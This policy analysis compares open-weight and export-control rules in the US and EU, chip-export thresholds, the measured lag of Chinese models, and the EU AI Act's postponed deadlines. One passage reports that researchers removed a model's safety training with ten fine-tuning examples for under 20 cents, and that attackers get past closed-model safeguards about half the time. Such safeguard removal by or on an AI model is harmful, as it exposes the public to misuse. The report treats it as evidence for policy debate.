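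Commerce gave practical reasons instead. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they used less compute and partly because closed developers had better secret methods. It also decided that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, because small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products such as translation software, and governments could examine the models for themselves.

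Anyone could also train a published model further and keep the result closed without needing a licence. The extra training could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

### A threshold that moved with open models

The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the strongest open one, since a spy has no reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. A licence was required only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching the best open model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, no closed model trained with fewer would have needed a licence. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to identify the strongest open model, and exporters could classify their own models using official guidance.

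The exemption was a sensible answer to the problem of fixed thresholds, but its wording was flawed because the binding note counts operations, while the Bureau's explanation compares how powerful the models are. If an open developer needed only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶, everyone would have the closed model's capability for free. On a literal reading, the closed model would still need a licence because it used more operations than the open one. DeepSeek-V3 had shown a month earlier that gaps in efficiency can be that large, roughly matching Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of its compute.

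Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The bureau said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. It didn't discuss open models. The licence requirement for weights was never tested in practice, and its withdrawal isn't evidence for or against its assumptions.

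### The assumptions in 2026

The moving threshold would have cancelled the licence requirement if open models had caught up with closed ones. They are still behind, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gap at less than a year. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap in cyber capabilities of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

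One of the models behind that estimate was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which CAISI (2026) called probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Britain's AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks, such as reverse engineering software and exploiting flaws in websites. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading models four months earlier. These tasks are narrow and cover a single field, and the gap may be wider on long attacks against whole networks. If the general gap is similar, the Diffusion rule would have protected a new closed model for about half a year before an open model made the licence pointless.

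Because the exemption had no upper limit, it also depended on developers not publishing dangerous weights. Commerce promised to monitor the risks, but nothing in the rule let officials stop a release. Government experts expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to be dangerous. GLM-5.2 is almost certainly more capable than the first such models, which arrived in 2025. Either anyone can now download a model as dangerous as the experts expected, or they set the threshold too low and the licence would have covered models that didn't need it.

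Some developers check how dangerous a model could become before they release its weights. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had not rated as highly dangerous. This showed restraint, but it was one company's choice about one release, and the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies that answer to a different government.

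Commerce's remaining assumption was that governments cannot usefully control published information. This is plainly true of a file that thousands of people have already copied. But a government could require tests or a warning period before a developer publishes a model, at least for developers it can regulate. The European Union requires tests.

### What an open release adds

Opponents of unrestricted release point out that it can't be undone. If somebody finds a dangerous ability in an open model, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people with bad intentions switch to it. Safeguards are also easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

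That experiment also shows that closed models are vulnerable, because the 20 cents paid for fine-tuning one through OpenAI's own service. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers get past ordinary safeguards on closed models about half the time when they have ten attempts. But a company can notice an attacker and close the account, while nobody monitors a private copy of an open model.

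AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open models with making AI more transparent, letting many outsiders probe for flaws and making the market less concentrated, although it says they pose unique risks. Users can also keep an open model if a supplier raises prices, goes bankrupt or has a dispute with their government. *The Open-Weight Paradox* stresses this benefit for poorer countries, citing a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offer the chips used for AI.

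The same paper argues that restrictions push risk into places where it is harder to see, because people who can't get a model openly may turn to smuggled chips, informal copies or suppliers outside Western rules. As evidence, it cites a ring that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling case concerns hardware, and the survey mostly concerns employees who want a chatbot at work, so neither shows how a would-be attacker would respond if a particular set of weights stayed private.

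The marginal-risk test measures what a model's release adds to what people can already get from search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. Both sides often skip this comparison and argue as if the technology would not exist without the release. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out one version of the test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, such as phishing emails, then assesses the existing risk, the existing defences, how much an open model increases the risk, and how hard it would be to defend against the increase. The analyst also has to state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies and found the research too weak to establish the marginal risk in most cases.

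In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, used the same marginal-risk test in a report on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended monitoring. The Diffusion rule relied on that report, and its moving threshold also applies the test, since it lifts the control on any closed model whose theft would add no risk.

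The test has a weakness when releases come in quick succession. Suppose regulators object only to a release that raises the available capability by more than 10%, and each new open model raises it by 5%. Every release passes, but after twelve, capability has risen by 1.05¹² − 1, or about 80%. Each developer can also defend its release by pointing out that a rival's model is nearly as good. Fixing the baseline at a particular date would solve this, but the test would then sometimes block a model that adds nothing to what is already available.

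NTIA noted that closed models are a good indicator of what open models will be able to do later. A government that tests a closed model and finds a dangerous ability therefore has some time to prepare before open models have it, though only four to seven months at the current gap in cyber capabilities.

### Europe's conditional exemption

The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the first two duties, and Article 54(6) exempts those based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk. Article 55 also requires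 their providers to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

To qualify, a model must have downloadable weights and a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama licence would fail on that ground because it requires very large companies to ask for permission. Llama 3.1 405B would lose the relief under any licence because its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

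Because a duty to secure a model is hard to apply when anyone may copy it, the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps providers show that they comply, ends the security measures once a provider publishes the weights. It also drops them for any model less capable than one already available for download. This threshold rises as more capable open models are released, and it is nearly the same as the Commerce Department's. The provider of an open model with systemic risk must still test it, and can do so before release, when the results can still affect whether to publish the weights.

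### From tolerance to encouragement

Commerce exempted open weights on the grounds that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, goes further and encourages them. It argues that start-ups can use open models without depending on a supplier, that businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and that researchers need them for rigorous experiments. It also says there is "geostrategic value" in having the world build on American models instead of foreign ones. The plan leaves each release decision to the developer and proposes help such as better access to compute.

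In August 2026 the administration excluded open models from its voluntary framework for testing advanced AI before release, which an executive order had required that June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework, which is not public, defines a covered frontier model as closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* read the exclusion as a possible sign that the administration wants more American open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) included a more mundane explanation from the consultant Joseph Hoefer, who said a framework built on voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

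The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. China may also be reconsidering, although the evidence is a single weak source. The news site Forkast reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to model weights. The EU has kept its conditional exemption.

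The differences are easiest to see with one model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and more capable than any open rival.

| Instrument | If the weights stay closed | If the developer publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule (withdrawn) | Export licence, normally refused outside allied countries | No licence |
| EU AI Act | Full systemic-risk duties | The same duties, except security after release |
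| AI Action Plan | Developer's choice | Developer's choice, with encouragement to publish |
| US testing framework of August 2026 | Voluntary review if it poses a national security risk | No review |

### Verdicts

The Diffusion rule's licence requirement and its exemption are in tension. Requiring a licence for closed weights makes sense only if the best of them are dangerous in the wrong hands, while exempting open weights assumes that it is acceptable for anyone to have the best of those. Both assumptions could easily be true if open models were a year or more behind closed ones. If the gap is only a few months, both are true only if models become dangerous within those few months of progress. The June 2026 export order on two closed models depends on the same narrow gap.

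The Diffusion rule and the AI Act differ in purpose. Commerce wanted to keep American technology from adversaries, and the EU wants providers to examine powerful models before Europeans use them. If an open model passed the European tests and was harmless to publish, both policies would have worked. The Action Plan and the AI Act also differ mainly in purpose, since a government can promote open models and still expect developers to test the strongest ones.

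The Diffusion rule's licence and the Action Plan would have been in tension if they had ever operated together. The plan calls for leading American open models, and under the rule's moving threshold, each improvement in those models would have freed more closed models from the licence requirement. Both policies could have succeeded if "leading" meant the best open models, still some way behind the closed ones. But if it meant the best models of any kind, no model would have needed a licence once the plan succeeded.

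The August 2026 framework is also in tension with the AI Act. Leaving open models out of US testing is safe only while none of them reaches the level that would trigger a review. The EU's duties, however, are worth imposing on open models only if some of them need checking. Both assumptions can be right for now because the EU also looks for harms unrelated to national security. They could no longer both be right if an open model matched the closed models now under review, which could happen within months, based on the British figures for cyber capabilities.

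## US chip export controls and the measured gap with Chinese models

The United States never enforced its controls on model weights, but since October 2022 it has restricted exports of the chips used to train models. A January 2026 rule lets Nvidia apply to sell its H200 chip to companies in China, but a November 2026 rule requires data centres in Malaysia, or anywhere else, to seek permission before renting large numbers of the same chip to those companies.

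Officials defended the first rule as a way to strengthen American technology and the second as a way to deny China the power of that technology. Whether both arguments can be right depends on how much access to chips affects who has the best models, and on how much a lead of several months matters.

### How the rules measure a chip

The October 2022 limits covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. The measure of arithmetic speed is now called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on, so a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter, less precise numbers. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

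A chip needed a licence in 2022 if it reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to subject a chip to controls. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could split one powerful processor into several small ones that each fell below the TPP limit. A lower tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips, or 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

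The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had very fast memory. A model has to read its weights from memory for every fragment of text it generates, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic after training. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them. The Trump administration halted its sale to China in April 2025, citing its memory and connection speeds. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration reversed that decision three months later. Nvidia then agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China, and Chinese regulators began discouraging companies from buying the chip.

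The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for exporting the much faster H200 to China. Officials used to refuse license applications by default, but now consider each one individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or exceed half the number of units it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

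| Date | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800 TPP and a 600 GB/s connection | Covers Nvidia's A100 and H100, but not the A800 or H800 |
| October 2023 | 4,800 TPP alone, with lower limits for dense chips | Covers the A800 and H800, but not the H20 |
| April 2025 | Memory and connection speed | Halts H20 sales until July |
| January 2026 | Below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | H200 sales to China become possible |
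| November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP in total at a data centre | Licence needed to supply that much computing to Chinese companies |

The total processing performance (TPP) ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the figure that had triggered controls since 2022. The H800, which the 2023 rule banned, has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory. Measured by TPP alone, the United States had gone back to selling China chips as powerful as those it sold before October 2023.

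### The position in late 2026

Few H200s reached China at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports". Exports were low even though Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

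The Chinese government also required import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's American allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. But under the January rule, American officials were still generally to refuse licences for Chinese companies' sites outside China. As written, the two governments' conditions together allowed Chinese companies very few chips.

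Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in its third quarter. It then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) the same week, and it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, or about 758 H200 chips, with linked data centres counted as one. At half their peak speed, these chips would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations,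 the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The rule also requires licences for most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. It exempts computing for the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for H200 sales in January, but in November it published a remote-access rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

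Congress has mostly favoured denying China access to chips. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to rented computing, and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The Senate had earlier backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. Negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill in December 2025, although the January rule's certificate about American orders serves part of the same purpose. Any bill still pending lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

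### Two theories of what chips are for

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and needed "as large of a lead as possible". The case for denying chips to China follows from that goal and rests on the assumptions that compute largely determines AI capability, and that a lead of months matters because decisive capabilities are close.

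Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the argument about timing most plainly in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, he argued, the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead, because AI systems would help build their successors. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

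The case for selling chips to China rests on longer-term effects. Most AI software runs on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes work. Chinese engineers who stay with Nvidia aren't improving Huawei's tools, and the revenue from sales pays for Nvidia's next chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

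Neither theory covers the smaller military systems that *The LLM Mirage* warns about. Ukraine's army, for example, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on cheap, low-powered boards. *The LLM Mirage* also argues that because officials never defined the military harm they wanted to prevent, nobody had to produce evidence of it before reversing the controls.

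### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has measured the gap by giving Chinese and American models the same tests. When CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, which made it harder for developers to prepare.

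CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the published scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 999, so V4 should solve about a quarter of the tasks that Opus has an even chance of solving. V4's overall level was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

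DeepSeek's published results made V4 look only about two months behind American models. But DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, but the best American models also score close to 100%, so the contests are no longer useful for comparing them. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

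Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out two months after V4 and did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall performance matched that of a model six months older, and its hacking performance that of one four months older. The apparent gain of two months doesn't show up on PortBench, the test that was hardest to prepare for. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, no better than V4 within the margin of error.

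Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, according to NIST. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, but CAISI is a government body. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on an Epoch AI index.

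| Model | Assessed by | Field | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures compare release dates, which makes the Chinese companies look closer to the American ones than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If an American company holds a model back for three months, a six-month gap between releases means a gap of about nine months between finished models. CAISI may also be biased because it belongs to the department that licenses chip exports, but it reduced that risk somewhat by fixing its list of tests before seeing V4's results.

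None of the figures measures how much of the lag comes from export controls. Without the controls, Chinese companies might be level with US companies, or they might still be behind for other reasons.

### What a compute gap is worth

China's shortage of chips looks much larger than its lag in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

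Seven per cent is a 14-fold disadvantage, which better training methods can eventually make up for. If training becomes g times more efficient every year, a developer with k times less compute will match what the leader can do today after t years, once gᵗ = k, which gives

t = ln k / ln g

With k = 14 and g = 3, t is 2.64/1.10, or about 2.4 years. The result depends heavily on g. Estimates of g for past language models range from 1.8 to 5.3, which puts t between 4.5 and 1.6 years.

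The calculation unrealistically holds the follower's compute constant. If that compute also grew fourfold a year, matching the six-month doubling time for frontier training runs, the follower would improve 12-fold a year in total and reach today's frontier in about 13 months. It would still be behind, because the leader would also have improved in those 13 months.

The ratio of 14 is also rough. It compares two data centres rather than two countries or two training runs, and the models that CAISI tested came out months before the estimate. Chinese developers can also learn from American models' outputs or rent chips abroad. With g = 3, a lag of eight months corresponds to a disadvantage of only about twofold under the formula. Something other than the size of the largest data centre must explain most of the difference between twofold and 14.

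Supporters of denial reasonably reply that developers need chips to run models as well as to train them. If two countries have equally good and efficient models, the one with 14 times as many chips can run 14 times as many copies, whether to look for software flaws or to do AI research. Better training methods won't close that gap if both sides have them.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary so widely that they are hard to use. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The low end would barely affect the balance between the US and China, while the high end would be enough to fill several large data centres, though smugglers probably spread the chips among many buyers.

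Renting chips can more easily go unnoticed. Technopolis News, a small outlet, reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which nobody may sell to China, but it doesn't explain what the signs are. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it quotes, says the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. That would be consistent with what the November rule targets.

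The government may also have left a gap in the controls by accident. Since late 2023, Chinese-owned companies have needed a licence for advanced chips even outside China. But that requirement had moved into the text of the AI Diffusion rule by May 2025, when officials stopped enforcing the rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that officials did not confirm the requirement still applied until 31 May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips such companies bought during that year. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

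### An earlier threshold that kept rising

The United States also limited computer exports by processing power in the 1990s, measuring it in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, a civilian buyer in China could have a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. By January 2002, the US had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times higher, because ordinary commercial computers kept exceeding it.

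The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised these changes several times. In 1998 it found that the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford study with too little evidence for its claim that exports of such computers could no longer be controlled. It also found that officials had not analysed what countries of concern might do with them. In 2000 the GAO called the whole system ineffective, because a buyer could link many machines below the limit into one that exceeded it. Two years later it found the case for a limit of 190,000 MTOPS inadequate. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure that gives more weight to processors designed for scientific work.

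The November 2026 rule avoids the problem of linked machines by counting a data centre's total TPP and treating connected sites as one. But its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is also fixed. If training efficiency triples every year, that threshold in late 2028 will allow as much training as 108,000,000 TPP does today, or about 6,800 H200s. Officials will then have to lower the threshold to keep the same restriction, while chipmakers will probably ask them to raise it.

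### Selling and denying at once

In their strongest forms, the two theories rest on conflicting assumptions about when decisive AI capabilities will arrive. Denying China chips works only if these capabilities arrive before China can make enough good chips for itself. If they arrive later, the controls will have achieved little and given Huawei a protected home market. The case for selling depends on a later arrival, because dependence takes years to build, and a larger share of the Chinese market would do little to make up for losing the race in the meantime.

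Export rules can be less extreme than the theories behind them. A government could allow sales of chips that are too old and too few to change the AI race, but good enough to keep Chinese engineers on Nvidia's software. The January rule resembles this, but its limits are loose. Nvidia's next-generation B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so a buyer can replace one with two or three H200s, though this uses more electricity. The rule caps the number of chips at half of American shipments, which could still be very large for a popular chip.

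A more promising policy would be to sell China chips but not the machines that make them, which the United States has also restricted since 2022. The more slowly Huawei's chip output grows, the longer Chinese companies would need Nvidia.

However, Beijing can refuse to depend on American chips. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted on the day officials posted the January rule that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, thought China was rejecting the H200. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, says the Chinese government would rather create demand for its own chipmakers. It can license imports so that American chips enter only where Huawei has no alternative. China would then get the extra compute that worries one camp in Washington without the dependence that the other camp hopes for. The $2.4 billion in sales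 shows that Chinese companies want the chips, but it is weak evidence of lasting dependence because their government decides how many they can have.

The rule on renting is hard to reconcile with the case for selling. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia writes its software for Nvidia, just as a buyer would, and the United States can cut it off much more easily than if the chips were in Shanghai. Those who want to keep Chinese companies dependent on US chips should therefore prefer renting to selling. Opposing both makes sense if the goal is to deny those companies computing power.

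The January and November rules are therefore in tension, but they don't directly conflict. Both call for case-by-case decisions, so officials could apply a single standard, such as approving older chips in modest numbers for customers who aren't training frontier models. If they approved large sales inside China and refused most rentals outside it, neither theory would explain the result. The most likely reason would be revenue, since the government collects a 25% tariff on H200s bound for China.

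## The EU AI Act's postponed deadlines and forecasts of AI progress

The American case for denying chips to China assumes that decisive AI capabilities could arrive within a few years. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators mainly argued that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Their stated reasons had nothing to do with the pace of AI, even though the delay seems to assume that not much will happen before the new deadlines.

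### The calendar before and after

A system is high-risk under the Act if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or helping the police. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data, keep records and allow human oversight.

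The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, all of its rules would apply by 2 August 2027. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that November, would delay the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to lighten regulation. The rules for listed uses would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The rules for products would start twelve months after that confirmation, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest.

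Parliament wanted fixed dates that companies could plan around, and voted for them in March 2026 by 569 to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal in May, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made the Commission's two latest dates the fixed deadlines. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started.

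| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
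| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For some systems the delay will last much longer than the table shows. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a program for ranking job applicants on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

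The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Providers have had to meet them since August 2025, although the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

The EU delayed its rules on particular uses of AI but went ahead with its rules on the most capable models. Legislators who expected AI progress to stall would have had more reason to do the opposite.

### Waiting for standards

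The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must be suitably accurate and robust, but the Act doesn't specify which tests a hiring program should pass or what error rate is acceptable. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply these details. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Without them, each company must interpret the requirements itself, without knowing whether the authorities will agree.

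The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. In the preamble to the Omnibus, legislators blamed the postponement on late standards and guidance, and on member states that had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They argued that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs too much.

This problem was less severe for general-purpose models, because their providers could rely on the voluntary code of practice while they waited for standards. The Commission says most of the relevant providers of advanced models have signed the code.

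For 16 months, people turned down by an automated hiring system will lack safeguards they would have had under the original Act. This makes it hard to accept the legislators' statement that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but they mostly help people after something has gone wrong.

### Whether the delay contains a forecast

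The delay depends on a forecast about standards, not AI progress. The new dates work only if the standards bodies finish in time for companies to use the standards. They have already missed one deadline, and if they miss the next, legislators will have to decide again in 2027 whether to postpone the rules. The Commission's original proposal would have let the rules start early if the standards were ready early, but it had the same weakness if they were late.

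Justifying the delay also requires assuming that unregulated high-risk systems will do less damage in the meantime than companies would suffer from having to comply without standards. The damage from these systems depends on how many employers, banks and police forces adopt them, and on how well the systems work. Neither version of the Omnibus had a clause that would bring the rules forward if AI improved or spread faster than expected.

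### Three views of the pace

In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

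Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a November 2026 report by Digg. Legg has used the term for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Most people couldn't derive general relativity, so a system could meet Legg's definition and still fall far short of passing Hassabis's test. The two forecasts may therefore be compatible.

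Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from October 2026 puts AGI between October 2028 and October 2029, at least two months after the last high-risk rules would start. Legg's forecast period ends 30 days after the first of those rules would start.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay matters on Legg's view. Suppose minimal AGI is equally likely to arrive on any day, as long as it hasn't arrived already. There were 402 days left before 2028 when Legg gave the estimate on 25 November, so the chance that it arrives within t days is

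P(t) = 1 − 0.35^(t/402)

This gives a 62% chance that minimal AGI arrives before the rules for listed uses start in December 2027. For the rules on products, the delay raises that chance from 48% to 80%. Only the 65% is Legg's, and the other figures assume a constant rate.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Hiring is closer to an open-ended task, since nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

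### Which view would justify the delay

The best defence of the delay rests on Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view that AI adoption is slow. The high-risk rules cover how institutions use AI, and if hospitals and employers take years to reorganise around it, fewer new systems will come into use before the rules apply. However, they also want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, so on their view the extra time is worth having only if authorities use it to prepare. Even if adoption is slow, existing systems can do harm, since a fairly crude program can already discriminate against job applicants.

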